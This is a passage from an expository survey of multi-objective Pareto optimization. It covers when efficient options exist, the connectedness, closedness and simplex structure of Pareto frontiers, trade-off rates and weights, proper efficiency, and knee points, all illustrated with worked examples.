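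Jiao and colleagues leave open which conditions are necessary and sufficient for a non-empty bounded section. They note that existing methods can help determine whether the largest objective is bounded below. For convenient, nondegenerate objectives, this condition is equivalent to having a non-empty bounded section. In general it is weaker. For the objectives x and y², for example, the larger of the two is bounded below, but every non-empty section is unbounded. The weaker condition therefore cannot replace the bounded section in the criterion of Kim and colleagues.

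Liu (2025), in *Existence of Solutions and Relative Regularity Conditions for Polynomial Vector Optimization Problems*, allows any closed feasible set, whether or not polynomials describe it. In the simplest form of Liu's test, an efficient option exists if every direction in which the feasible set extends to infinity makes the top-degree part of at least one objective positive. To see why, suppose that the options at least as good as some z were unbounded. Some sequence of them would then move off to infinity in a limiting direction. Dividing each objective by the distance from the origin raised to the power of its degree, and taking the limit, shows that no top-degree part is positive in that direction, which contradicts the assumption. The options at least as good as z therefore form a compact set, so an efficient option exists.

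Liu applies this test to y³ − x² − xy + 1 and x² − 1, with x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ y ≤ eˣ. The top-degree parts are y³ and x², and in every direction within the first quadrant at least one of them is positive, so an efficient option exists. Jiao and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because the boundary is exponential and the second objective contains no power of y. But their conditions do cover x⁴ + y², for which the simple form of Liu's test is inconclusive because the top-degree part, x⁴, vanishes along the y-axis.

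Liu's general condition, *relative regularity*, can handle x⁴ + y² by considering fewer directions, such as only those in which the options at least as good as z extend. When the section is bounded, relative regularity is equivalent to properness and the Palais–Smale condition. Efficient options can exist without relative regularity. For example, with objectives x − y and y − x on the half-line x = y ≥ 0, every option gives (0, 0) and is efficient, but the condition fails. Liu proves that it must hold whenever the efficient set is non-empty and bounded.

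Some earlier results required the constraints to be well behaved at infinity. *Existence of Pareto Solutions for Vector Polynomial Optimization Problems with Constraints* (Duan, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) related the Palais–Smale condition to properness for feasible sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. It assumed that, far from the origin, the gradients of the equality constraints are linearly independent. It also assumed that each option there has a direction that preserves the equalities to first order and moves inward from every inequality boundary the option touches.

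### Convex objectives

Duan and colleagues cite a theorem by Lee and co-authors that a problem with convex polynomial objectives has an efficient option exactly when it has a non-empty bounded section. Liu and colleagues specify that the theorem's feasible set is convex and described by polynomials. The result can fail for convex objectives that aren't polynomials. If both objectives equal eˣ and x can be any real number, every section is bounded, but no option is efficient because a smaller x is always better.

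A stronger requirement is that the weakly efficient set be non-empty and compact. *Characterizations of the Nonemptiness and Compactness of Solution Sets* (Deng, 1998) gives several necessary and sufficient conditions for this in convex problems. For continuous convex objectives on a closed convex set in finite dimensions, one equivalent condition is that each objective, minimised alone, has a non-empty bounded set of minimisers.

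This condition is sufficient because convexity then makes the set of options with fi(x) ≤ c bounded for every objective i and every number c. Let z be any fixed option. A weakly efficient option x cannot be strictly worse than z on every objective, so fi(x) ≤ fi(z) for at least one i. The weakly efficient set therefore lies in a union of m bounded sets and is itself bounded. It is also closed, and it is not empty because it contains every minimiser of f1.

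For the converse, suppose that the weakly efficient set is non-empty and compact. We can minimise f1 with upper bounds on the other objectives, and raise those bounds indefinitely. Convexity ensures that each problem has a solution once the bounds are high enough, and each solution is weakly efficient. The solutions therefore stay in a compact set, and any limit point of them minimises f1 without the bounds. All minimisers of f1 are weakly efficient, so they form a bounded set. The same argument works for the other objectives.

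The running example meets this condition because each objective has a single minimiser. If the objectives are instead 3x + 4y and 25(x² + y²), the first has no minimiser and the weakly efficient set is an unbounded ray.

### Infinitely many dimensions

In finite dimensions, a non-empty, closed and bounded section is compact, so an efficient option exists. Duan and colleagues credit this result to Borwein's 1983 paper. In infinite dimensions, closed and bounded sets need not be compact, and their frontiers can be empty.

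Suppose that each plan has a cost in each of infinitely many periods, with savings counted as negative costs, and that one plan dominates another if it costs no more in any period and less in at least one. Let plan k save 1 in each of the first k periods and nothing afterwards. Plan k + 1 always dominates plan k, so no plan is efficient. Yet the set of plans is closed and bounded in the space of sequences that tend to 0, where the distance between two sequences is their largest difference in any period. It is closed because any two plans are 1 apart. The period-by-period limit of the plans saves 1 in every period, so it does not tend to 0 and lies outside the space.

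Enlarging the space to all bounded sequences adds that limit but does not solve the problem. Let plan k now cost 0 in each of the first k periods and 1 in every later period. Each plan again dominates the one before. Their greatest lower bound, a cost of 0 in every period, belongs to the space but is at distance 1 from every plan. The set of plans is closed but does not contain this bound.

Borwein's paper rules out both failures with assumptions about the ordering cone, which determines what counts as an improvement. Every bounded decreasing family must have a greatest lower bound in the space and converge to it. If the cone is also closed, an efficient vector again exists whenever there is a non-empty, closed and bounded section.

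Sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum meet these requirements when the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If one sequence dominates another, the distance between them is the difference between their totals. Along a chain in a bounded set, the totals cannot fall without limit, so the sequences become arbitrarily close to one another. Because the space is complete, they converge to a limit in it. If the set is closed, this limit belongs to the set and is a lower bound of the chain. Zorn's lemma then gives an efficient vector, even if the set is not compact. Luc's *An Existence Theorem in Vector Optimization* proves a general theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces that allows arbitrary ordering cones and covers several earlier results.

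In *Dually Cone-Boundedness of a Set and Applications*, Durea and Stamate (2026) weaken the notion of boundedness. Let K be the ordering cone, which under the usual order consists of the vectors with no negative coordinate. A set is *cone-bounded* if all its members lie within some fixed distance of K. It is *dually cone-bounded* if every continuous linear function that is non-negative on K is bounded below on the set. Under the usual order, these functions are weighted sums of the coordinates with non-negative weights.

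Cone-boundedness and dual cone-boundedness coincide for finitely many objectives under the usual order. They can differ in three dimensions if K is a round cone, and in infinitely many dimensions even under the usual order. In one of Durea and Stamate's examples, the k-th sequence has k² in its first k positions, −k in the next and 0 afterwards. Its distance from K is k, which grows without bound, so the set of sequences is not cone-bounded. However, for any fixed non-negative weights that add up to 1, the first k positions carry at least half the weight when k is large, so the weighted sum is at least (k² − k)/2. Only finitely many of the sums can therefore be negative, so the set is dually cone-bounded.

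This property does not guarantee existence, because a weighted sum can be bounded below without attaining a minimum. Durea and Stamate show that, if K has a nonempty interior, a weakly efficient vector exists whenever one of the nonzero linear functions attains its minimum on the set. Their notion is more useful in the algebra of sets, where they show that it is in a sense the weakest boundedness condition that lets one cancel a common set from both sides of certain inclusions.

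### A checklist for a given problem

1. Check whether the largest objective is bounded below. If it is not, stop, because no option is even weakly efficient.
2. Look for one option z such that the options at least as good as z form a bounded set. In finite dimensions, with a closed feasible set and continuous objectives, an efficient option then exists.
3. For polynomials, examine the top-degree parts in every direction in which the feasible set extends to infinity. If they are inconclusive, check for convenience and nondegeneracy.
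4. For convex objectives on a closed convex set, minimise each one separately. If each has a non-empty bounded set of minimisers, an efficient option exists.
5. If these tests fail, find a bounded section and look for near-stationary sequences that escape to infinity. Check whether stationary options in that section attain the limits of their objective vectors.
6. With infinitely many objectives, check also that bounded decreasing families converge within the space.

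## The shape of a frontier

A frontier that exists can still be hard to work with. It may come in separate pieces, lack some of its limit points, have fewer dimensions than expected, or change greatly when the data change slightly. The running example has none of these problems. Its frontier is an unbroken curve that includes both endpoints, and moving the minimum of the second objective from x = 2 to x = 2.01 barely shifts it. Convexity rules out some of these problems, and a stronger form of convexity, together with a condition on the gradients, rules out all of them.

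### Connectedness

A set is *connected* if it cannot be split into two non-empty parts such that neither contains a limit of points in the other. Naccache proved in 1978 that a closed convex attainable set has a connected frontier if all its sections are compact. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh showed that the assumption about sections is redundant, because it holds whenever the frontier is non-empty.

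Attainable sets are seldom convex, even when the objectives are. In the running example, the attainable set is a curve. But if the objectives and the feasible set are convex, adding every vector that is worse than an attainable one produces a convex set with the same frontier. Naccache's theorem then applies if the enlarged set is closed. *Topological properties of the efficient point set* (Peleg, 1972) proves the stronger result that the frontier of a closed convex set is contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself, so it has no holes or gaps.

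These theorems are about objective vectors, but a search moves through options. If the Pareto set is connected and the objectives are continuous, the frontier is also connected. However, a connected frontier does not guarantee a connected Pareto set. When both objectives equal (x² − 1)², the frontier is the single point (0, 0), but the Pareto set consists of two separate points, −1 and 1.

Warburton proved in 1983 that convex objectives have a connected weakly efficient set when the feasible set is compact. The usual argument uses weighted sums of the objectives, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The minimisers of each sum form a convex set, which is connected. A small change in the weights cannot move the minimisers far from the previous set, so the union over all weights is connected.

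Hieu (2026), in *A connectedness result for convex polynomial multi-objective optimization without boundedness*, extended this connectedness result to convex polynomials on unbounded feasible sets. For example, it covers the problem of minimising x1² + x2² and (x1 − 1)² over the plane. If the first objective has positive weight, the minimiser lies on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If it has zero weight, every point of the line x1 = 1 is a minimiser. The weakly efficient set is therefore an unbounded T-shape. Earlier proofs required the set of minimisers to be bounded for each choice of weights, so they don't apply here because the line is unbounded.

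For two objectives u and v, Hieu picks the minimiser of u with the lowest v and the minimiser of v with the lowest u. These two options give upper bounds on u and v at the minimisers of every weighted sum with two positive weights. If the options within the bounds form a compact set, the older theorem applies. Otherwise, both objectives are constant along some direction, and Hieu projects the problem along it and repeats the argument with one fewer variable. With more objectives, Hieu fixes one choice of weights and joins it to every other choice by a line segment. Each segment corresponds to a problem with two objectives, so its minimisers form a connected set. All these sets contain the minimisers for the fixed weights, so their union is connected.

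It is still unknown whether a convex quadratic problem can have a disconnected efficient set. There is also no known example of convex objectives, polynomial or not, with a disconnected weakly efficient set.

Non-convex objectives can split a frontier into separate pieces. Let x range from 0 to 5, with f1(x) = x and f2(x) = (x − 1)²(4 − x). The second objective falls from 4 to 0 as x rises to 1, returns to 4 at x = 3, then falls to 0 at x = 4 and −16 at x = 5. The option x = 1 dominates every option with 1 < x ≤ 4, since these are worse on the first objective and no better on the second. The Pareto set consists of the interval from 0 to 1 and the options above 4.

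A finite frontier with more than one point is always topologically disconnected. For discrete problems, connectedness can instead mean that a chain of small changes leads from any efficient option to any other without leaving the efficient set. In *Connectedness of efficient solutions in multiple criteria combinatorial optimization*, Ehrgott derived a discrete definition from a theorem about linear programming and showed that connectedness can fail for spanning trees and for shortest paths, contradicting an earlier result.

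### Closedness

The broken frontier is also not closed. Options just above x = 4 are efficient, and their vectors approach (4, 0) as x falls to 4, but (1, 0) dominates (4, 0). The option x = 4 is still weakly efficient. Hamada and Ichiki (2019), in *Simpliciality of strongly convex problems*, prove that the weakly efficient set is closed within the feasible set when the objectives are continuous. This holds because an option that is strictly better than x on every objective is also strictly better than every option close enough to x. If the feasible set is closed, any limit point missing from the Pareto set is therefore still weakly efficient.

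With two objectives, a closed convex attainable set always has a closed frontier. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* (2016) proves this by contradiction. Suppose efficient vectors converge to v and an attainable vector u dominates v. If u were strictly better than v on both objectives, it would also dominate the efficient vectors close to v, which is impossible. So u ties with v on one objective, say the second, and is better on the first. An efficient vector close to v is then worse than u on the first objective, so it must be better than u on the second. Moving slightly from u towards that vector gives a point strictly better than v on both objectives. This point is attainable by convexity, so the same contradiction follows.

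With three objectives, the frontier of a compact convex set need not be closed. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a "tilted cone" adapted from a 1953 paper by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* gives an easily checked variant, a cone with its tip at (0, 0, 1). Its base, at y1 = 5, is the half of the disc (y2 − 1)² + (y3 − 1)² ≤ 1 with y3 ≤ 1.

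The vectors on the curved edge of the base with y2 between 0 and 1, such as (5, 0.2, 0.4) and (5, 0.04, 0.72), are efficient, except for the endpoint (5, 0, 1). For each of them, no other vector in the base is at least as good on both of the last two objectives. Vectors nearer the tip have a lower first coordinate, but they lie in smaller half discs. Viewed along the first axis, these half discs sit inside the base and touch its curved edge only at y2 = 0, y3 = 1. The tip dominates the endpoint because its first coordinate is 0 instead of 5 and its other coordinates are the same. A search that followed the edge to its end would therefore arrive at a dominated vector.

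### Dimension

A frontier for m objectives normally has dimension m − 1, so it is a curve for two objectives and a surface for three. It cannot have a higher dimension, because the values of m − 1 objectives determine the last one. Hamada (2017) points out in *Simple Problems* that if two frontier points differed in only one coordinate, one would dominate the other.

The dimension can be lower when objectives agree. Suppose the second objective in the running example is (x − a)² for some a > 0. The Pareto set is then the interval from 0 to a, and the frontier is the curve √f1 + √f2 = a. As a approaches 0, the curve shrinks towards the origin. At a = 0, both objectives are x², and the frontier is the single point (0, 0).

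Partial agreement between objectives can also remove a dimension from the frontier. If a third objective is the sum of the first two, one option dominates another on all three exactly when it does so on the first two. Adding the third objective therefore leaves the Pareto set unchanged, and a frontier that was a curve remains a curve.

### The simplex theorem

A function f is *strongly convex* if f(x) − (α/2)‖x‖² is convex for some α > 0, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Such a function curves upwards in every direction at least as strongly as some parabola. Both objectives in the running example are strongly convex with α = 2. The function eˣ is convex but not strongly convex, because it flattens out as x falls.

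A differentiable strongly convex function on the whole space has exactly one minimiser, and so does any weighted sum of such functions with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The possible weight vectors form a *simplex*, which is an interval for two objectives, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Let x*(w) be the option that minimises w1f1 + … + wmfm.

*Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems* (Hamada, Hayano and colleagues, 2019) proves that the map x* is smooth and covers the whole Pareto set when the problem is unconstrained and the objectives are strongly convex with continuous second derivatives. If the gradients of the m objectives also span m − 1 dimensions at every efficient option, the Pareto set and the frontier are both curved simplices. Each face of the simplex, where some weights are 0, corresponds to the Pareto set of the sub-problem with the remaining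 objectives. The corners correspond to the minimisers of the single objectives.

The main steps of the proof are as follows.

1. At an efficient option x, some weights satisfy w1∇f1(x) + … + wm∇fm(x) = 0, since otherwise some direction would improve every objective at once. By convexity, x then minimises the weighted sum, so x = x*(w). Conversely, every x*(w) is efficient, because an option that dominated it would have a weighted sum no larger than the unique minimum. The map x* therefore covers exactly the Pareto set.
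2. The equation in step 1 defines x*(w) implicitly. The derivative of its left side with respect to x is a weighted sum of the objectives' matrices of second derivatives. Strong convexity makes this sum positive definite, and so invertible. By the implicit function theorem, x*(w) varies smoothly with w.
3. If two weight vectors had the same minimiser, the gradients there would satisfy two independent linear equations and span at most m − 2 dimensions. The rank condition excludes this, so x* is one-to-one. The rank condition also ensures that any small change in the weights moves x* at a non-zero rate, so the inverse map is smooth.
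4. If two efficient options had the same objective vector, both would minimise the same weighted sum, so they would be the same option. The Pareto set and the frontier therefore correspond one-to-one, and a further calculation shows that this correspondence is smooth in both directions.
5. Setting some weights to 0 leaves a sub-problem that is also strongly convex, so the same argument gives the faces.

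In the running example, let the weights be 1 − t and t. The equation in step 1 becomes 2(1 − t)x + 2t(x − 2) = 0, which gives x = 2t. As t runs from 0 to 1, x runs from 0 to 2 and passes through each point of the Pareto set once. The gradients 2x and 2(x − 2) are never both 0, so they span one dimension, as the rank condition requires. The endpoints 0 and 2 minimise the first and second objectives respectively.

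Hamada and Ichiki give an example with three variables and the three objectives a(x1 − 1)² + x2² + x3², x1² + (x2 − 1)² + x3² and x1² + x2² + (x3 − 1)², where a > 0. If a = 1, the Pareto set is the flat triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If a = 4, the corners are the same but the triangle bulges, and minimising the equally weighted sum of the objectives gives (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) instead of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

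Under strong convexity, the Pareto set and the frontier are continuous images of a simplex even without the rank condition, so both are connected and compact. They therefore have none of the gaps or missing limit points seen in the earlier examples.

Ordinary convexity is not enough for the theorem. Hamada and colleagues warn that earlier literature had attributed the simplex structure to every convex problem. The single objective eˣ is a counterexample, because its Pareto set is empty. Another counterexample, from Hamada, is minimising f1(x) = 0 and f2(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1. The Pareto set of f1 alone is the whole interval, but that of the full problem is only x = 0, so the smaller problem's Pareto set cannot be a face of the larger one's.

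Strong convexity is not necessary, however, and an increasing transformation of the objectives can sometimes produce it. In a location problem, the objectives are the distances from a site to several given points. These distances are not strongly convex, but their squares are, and squaring keeps distances in the same order. If the given points are the corners of a simplex, the Pareto set is that simplex.

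### When the rank condition fails

Hamada and colleagues use the objectives x² + y² + z², x + y + x² + y² + z² and −(x + y) + x² + 2y² + z² to show what can go wrong. All three are strongly convex, and their minimisers form a triangle. At the origin, their gradients are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), which span one dimension instead of two. Whenever the second and third weights are equal, the origin minimises the weighted sum. The map x* therefore sends a line segment across the triangle of weights to a single point, and the Pareto set consists of two regions that meet only at the origin.

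Adding εz to the first objective, for any ε other than 0, restores the simplex. Hamada and colleagues prove that such a repair is possible whenever the number of variables, n, satisfies n ≥ m and n > 2m − 4. Adding a linear function to each objective then establishes the rank condition for almost every choice of these functions (all but a set of measure zero), including arbitrarily small ones. Three objectives require at least three variables, four require five, and five require seven. Hamada and Ichiki later showed that changing m − 1 of the objectives is enough.

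The requirement on n comes from counting equations. For the gradients to span at most m − 2 dimensions, their components must satisfy 2(n − m + 2) independent equations. This number exceeds n when n > 2m − 4, and n variables cannot generally satisfy more than n equations. With four objectives and four variables, there are only four equations. Hamada and colleagues construct a strongly convex problem of this size in which the rank condition still fails after every sufficiently small linear change.

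### Stability

Adding small linear functions to strongly convex objectives also moves the Pareto set only slightly. Hamada and colleagues prove that if the added functions are small enough, x*(w) moves by less than any chosen distance for all weights at once. In the running example, adding δx to the second objective changes x = 2t to x = (2 − δ/2)t, so no option moves by more than |δ|/2. The dimension of the Pareto set can still change. When both objectives are x², adding an arbitrarily small nonzero linear function to one of them turns the Pareto set from a point into a short interval.

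Without strong convexity, a small change in the attainable set can change the frontier abruptly. If the attainable set is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 1), only (0, 1) is efficient. Lowering the other end to (1, 0.999) makes the entire segment efficient. Its points were already weakly efficient, and moving right along the segment now slightly improves the second objective while worsening the first.

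This jump matters little to a chooser, since no new vector is more than 0.001 better than (0, 1) on the second objective. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* uses a distance between frontiers that reflects this. Two frontiers are within ε of each other if every point on either one has a point on the other that is at most ε worse on each objective. For closed and bounded attainable sets, this distance is never larger than the distance between the attainable sets, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. In the example, the frontiers are 0.001 apart. A small change in the attainable set therefore changes the quality of the available compromises only slightly, even if it greatly changes the set of efficient vectors.

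### Tracing and fitting

When a Pareto set is connected, an algorithm can start from one efficient option and trace the rest. With strongly convex objectives, for example, it can begin at the minimiser of f1 and change the weights slightly. It uses the derivative of x* to predict the next option, then solves the gradient equation again to correct the prediction. Hamada and colleagues cite a generalised homotopy method by Hillermeier that can find an entire connected Pareto set in this way. On the broken frontier, a method that starts at x = 0 and moves only through neighbouring efficient options stops at x = 1, where f2 is 0. It misses the options with x above 4, where f2 falls as low as −16.

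If the Pareto set is a simplex, an algorithm can also fit a surface to a small number of computed points. One option is a *Bézier simplex*, a polynomial surface whose shape depends on its control points. In the running example, the frontier (4t², 4(1 − t)²) is a quadratic Bézier curve, so the points (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0) at t = 0, 1/2 and 1 determine it.

The correspondence between faces and sub-problems reduces the work further. A cubic Bézier surface over a triangle has ten control points. Minimising the objectives one at a time gives the three at the corners, and minimising them in pairs gives six more along the edges. Only the interior point then has to be fitted from the full problem.

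Hamada and colleagues apply the same idea to ridge regression, which minimises a model's squared error plus λ times the squared length of its coefficient vector. Analysts usually solve this problem repeatedly for different values of λ. If the error and the squared length are treated as separate objectives, the solutions form a single curve that can be approximated from a few computed points. They add a small multiple μ of the squared length to the error to make the first objective strongly convex, so the curve covers only values of λ from μ upwards.

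Non-convex problems can also have the simplex structure. Hamada calls a problem *simple* if, for it and each of its sub-problems, the Pareto set is shaped like a simplex and the objectives map that set one-to-one onto the frontier, continuously in both directions. He found that no problem in ZDT or DTLZ, two widely used suites for testing search algorithms, is simple. A method that builds a surface from its faces therefore cannot rely on this structure in those tests.

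## Measuring the trade-off at a point on the frontier

A small move along a frontier improves one objective and worsens another. When there are two objectives and the frontier is smooth, the *trade-off rate* at a point is the frontier's slope there, df2/df1. It is negative because f2 falls as f1 rises.

In the running example, a small change dx in x changes f1 by 2x dx and f2 by −2(2 − x) dx, so df2/df1 = −(2 − x)/x. At x = 0.5 the slope is −3, so a small loss on f1 brings a gain about three times as large on f2. The slope is −1 at x = 1 and −1/3 at x = 1.5, so the same gain on f2 requires a larger loss on f1 as x increases.

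The slope describes only small moves. Going from x = 0.5 to x = 1 lowers f2 by 1.25 and raises f1 by 0.75, so f2 falls by an average of 5/3 per unit increase in f1. A finite list of options has only average rates like this one, such as the 20 and 65 euros per hour between neighbouring efficient flights.

### Weights as prices

The slope is closely related to the gradients of the objectives, the vectors that point in the direction of steepest increase. Let x be an option in the interior of the feasible set. The set of all weighted averages of the gradients at x, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, is closed, bounded and convex, so it contains one vector, g, that is closest to the zero vector.

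Suppose that g is not zero. Every gradient then has an inner product of at least ‖g‖² with g, since otherwise a small step from g towards that gradient would lead to an average closer to zero. A small enough move from x in the direction −g therefore lowers every objective, so x is not even weakly efficient. (Some gradient algorithms for several objectives use this direction.) Hence at every weakly efficient option in the interior, some non-negative weights, not all zero, satisfy

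w1∇f1(x) + … + wm∇fm(x) = 0.

On the boundary of the feasible set, the weighted gradients need not sum to zero. Kim and colleagues use a version of the condition that also covers objectives with kinks. It requires the sum of the weighted gradients to be perpendicular to the boundary, so that the weighted sum of the objectives cannot be lowered further without leaving the feasible set.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If both objectives are −x², it holds at x = 0, which is the worst option. According to *Multiobjective Balanced Gradient Flow* (2025), every option that meets the condition is weakly efficient if the objectives are convex, and efficient if they are strictly convex, meaning that their graphs contain no straight stretches. Convexity alone does not guarantee efficiency, since with the objectives x and y², every option with y = 0 meets the condition but none is efficient.

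With two objectives, the condition means that one gradient is zero or that the gradients point in opposite directions. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes maps that use the angle between the gradients to show how close each option is to being locally efficient.

The weights also determine the slope. A small move along the frontier satisfies w1 df1 + w2 df2 = 0, so df2/df1 = −w1/w2 whenever w2 is positive. In the running example, the weights 1 − t and t give x = 2t, so the slope −(1 − t)/t equals −(2 − x)/x, as before. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that, for any number of objectives, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the minimisers unchanged.

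The ratio of the weights therefore gives the rate of exchange between the objectives. At x = 0.5 it is 3 to 1, so one unit of f1 counts as much as three units of f2, and a small move along the frontier leaves the weighted sum unchanged to first order. Someone who values a unit of f1 at more than three units of f2 should choose a lower x, and someone who values it at less should choose a higher one.

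The same trade-off rate appears as a Lagrange multiplier when f1 has an upper limit. Minimising f2 subject to f1 ≤ 0.25 gives x = 0.5 and a multiplier of 3. Raising the limit by 0.01 should therefore lower the best attainable f2 by about 0.03, and the exact reduction is 0.0296. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price.

### Partial and total trade-offs

With three objectives, the frontier is normally a surface, and the rate of exchange between two of them depends on how the third changes. A *partial trade-off* holds all the other objectives fixed, while a *total trade-off* lets them change too, so its value depends on the direction of the move along the frontier.

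Suppose the three objectives are the squared distances to the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The option (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is efficient, and its weights are also 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Any small move along the frontier satisfies df1/2 + df2/4 + df3/4 = 0. The table shows three such moves, scaled so that f1 improves by one unit.

| Move | Change in f1 | Change in f2 | Change in f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
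| Holding f3 fixed | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Straight towards (1, 0, 0) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| In the direction (1, 1, −2) | −1 | −1 | +3 |

The partial trade-off df2/df1 is −2, which is minus the ratio of the weights. On the straight path the total trade-off is only −1, because half of the loss falls on f3. In the third case the total trade-off is positive, because f1 and f2 both improve while f3 worsens.

Partial trade-offs do not exist if the frontier has too few dimensions. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, consider (x − 1)², x² and (x + 1)² for a single real variable x. The frontier is a curve, and no small move along it changes two of the objectives while keeping the third fixed. The weights that make the gradients cancel are not unique either, so they do not give a single set of trade-off rates. At x = 0.2, for example,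 the weights could be (0.2, 0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) or (0.6, 0, 0.4).

### Proper efficiency

At x = 0 in the running example, the reduction in f2 per unit increase in f1 is infinite. Moving from 0 to a small positive x lowers f2 by 4 − (2 − x)² = x(4 − x) and raises f1 by x². The ratio of the reduction to the increase is (4 − x)/x, which is 39 at x = 0.1 and 399 at x = 0.01. Although x = 0 is efficient, almost anyone who cares about both objectives would prefer to move away from it.

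A. M. Geoffrion's definition of 1968 excludes such points. An efficient option z is *properly efficient* if there is a finite number M with the following property. For every objective i and every feasible x with fi(x) < fi(z), some objective j has fj(x) > fj(z) and

(fi(z) − fi(x)) / (fj(x) − fj(z)) ≤ M.

One value of M must work for every x and every i, but only one of the worsened objectives has to satisfy the bound.

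No M works for z = 0, because the ratio (4 − x)/x grows without bound as x approaches 0. For z strictly between 0 and 2, moving to a larger x that improves f2 gives a ratio of (4 − z − x)/(z + x), which is below (2 − z)/z. By symmetry, moves that improve f1 have ratios below z/(2 − z). The larger of these two bounds serves as M, so every such z is properly efficient. At z = 0.5, M is 3, which is the absolute value of the frontier's slope at that point.

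Giovannelli and colleagues cite a result that, in convex problems, the properly efficient options are exactly those that minimise a weighted sum with all weights positive. The endpoints 0 and 2 are not properly efficient because each minimises a weighted sum only when one of the weights is zero.

Jiménez and Novo (2003) observe in *A Notion of Local Proper Efficiency in the Borwein Sense* that a properly efficient option with very high or very low trade-offs hardly differs, to a human chooser, from a weakly efficient one. Proper efficiency only requires M to be finite, so M could be a million. *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions* (2019) therefore studies a stricter notion in which the chooser sets the bound in advance. In the running example, setting M = 3 leaves the options from 0.5 to 1.5.

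When the list of options is finite, every efficient option is properly efficient, because there are only finitely many trade-off ratios to bound. *New Results on Proper Efficiency for a Class of Vector Optimization Problems* (Huong, Yao and Yen, 2021) states that the same is true of linear objectives under linear constraints.

### When no option is properly efficient

Kim and colleagues give an example with efficient options but no properly efficient ones. Let f(x) = (−x², x) for x ≥ 0. Every option is efficient, because raising x improves the first objective and worsens the second. Moving from z to a larger x gains x² − z² and loses x − z, so the gain per unit lost is x + z, which grows without limit as x increases, for every z.

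Here, small moves have moderate trade-offs and only distant options violate the bound, whereas at x = 0 in the running example, arbitrarily small moves violate it.

A condition on the attainable set detects this second kind of failure. The set's *recession cone*, which describes the directions in which the set extends to infinity, must contain no non-zero vector whose coordinates are all zero or negative. The cone consists of all limits of products tk yᵏ, where the yᵏ are attainable vectors and the tk are positive numbers that tend to 0. In the example, dividing (−x², x) by x² and letting x grow gives the limit (−1, 0), which is in the cone, so the condition fails.

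Every problem with a properly efficient option z satisfies this condition. Suppose instead that the cone contains a non-zero vector d with no positive coordinate, and let di be negative. Along the corresponding attainable vectors, the gain on objective i relative to z grows in proportion to 1/tk. Any loss on another objective becomes negligible compared with 1/tk, because the limit has no positive coordinate. The ratio of gain to loss therefore eventually exceeds every M, which contradicts the proper efficiency of z.

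The recession-cone condition does not guarantee a properly efficient option. When both objectives equal eˣ, the recession cone contains only non-negative multiples of (1, 1), so the condition holds, but no option is even efficient. Kim and colleagues prove that a properly efficient option exists if the objectives also satisfy properness, M-tameness or either version of the Palais–Smale condition at every level. Jiao and colleagues show that the recession-cone condition is necessary and sufficient when the objectives are convenient polynomials that are nondegenerate at infinity.

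The objectives need not be bounded below. With f(x) = (x, x²) on the whole real line, the first objective has no lower bound, but the attainable set extends to infinity only in the direction (0, 1). Every negative x is properly efficient.

When the feasible set is unbounded, efficient options can fail to be properly efficient even if the objectives are simple. Huong, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Efficiency in Linear Fractional Vector Optimization via Benson’s Characterization*, discuss the objectives −x2 and x2/(x1 + x2 + 1) with both variables non-negative. The efficient options are those with x2 = 0. Moving from any of them to an option with positive x2 has a gain-to-loss ratio of x1 + x2 + 1, which can be arbitrarily large. By contrast, when the objectives are ratios of linear functions like these and the feasible set is bounded and defined by linear inequalities, every efficient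 option is properly efficient.

### The Benson, Henig and Borwein definitions

H. P. Benson added to the attainable set every vector that is worse than one of its members, and drew rays from f(z) through every vector in the enlarged set. In his definition, the option z is proper if no ray, and no limit of these rays, points in a direction that improves some objective and worsens none. M. I. Henig instead counted more changes as improvements, so that a large gain on one objective can outweigh a small loss on another. In his definition, z is proper if it remains efficient under at least one such broader notion of improvement.

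Kim and colleagues note that both definitions agree with Geoffrion's under the usual order. J. M. Borwein's definition is weaker because it uses only limits of directions from f(z) to vectors that approach f(z), so it can miss failures far from f(z). Every option in the example (−x², x) is proper by Borwein's definition and improper by the other three. In the running example, the failure at x = 0 is local, so all four definitions exclude it.

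### Knee points

A *knee* is a point on the frontier where a small improvement in any objective causes a large loss in at least one other. Knees are often recommended when the chooser has stated no preferences. However, according to Giovannelli and colleagues, no quantitative definition is widely accepted.

Their own definition builds on proper efficiency. For each efficient option, they take the largest ratio of gain to loss over all feasible moves and all pairs of objectives. The knee is the option where this largest ratio is smallest. In the running example, the largest ratio at x is the larger of (2 − x)/x and x/(2 − x), so the knee is x = 1, where both ratios equal 1.

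That is a weak knee, since a small gain on one objective there brings a loss of about the same size on the other. A corner can be much sharper. With the three vectors (0, 10), (1, 1) and (10, 0), moving from (1, 1) to either of the others gains one unit on one objective and loses nine on the other, so the worst ratio at (1, 1) is 1/9. On a smooth convex frontier for two objectives, the worst ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only where the slope is −1.

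With three objectives, the definition can give an unbounded ratio even at properly efficient options. On a smooth surface with positive weights, f1 can fall while f2 rises by almost nothing and f3 accounts for nearly all the loss, so the ratio of f1's fall to f2's rise has no upper limit. This can happen at properly efficient options because Geoffrion's definition requires only one worsened objective to satisfy the bound, while this definition includes every worsened objective. In their computations, Giovannelli and colleagues consider only directions in which both changes exceed a small threshold, so the result can depend on the threshold.

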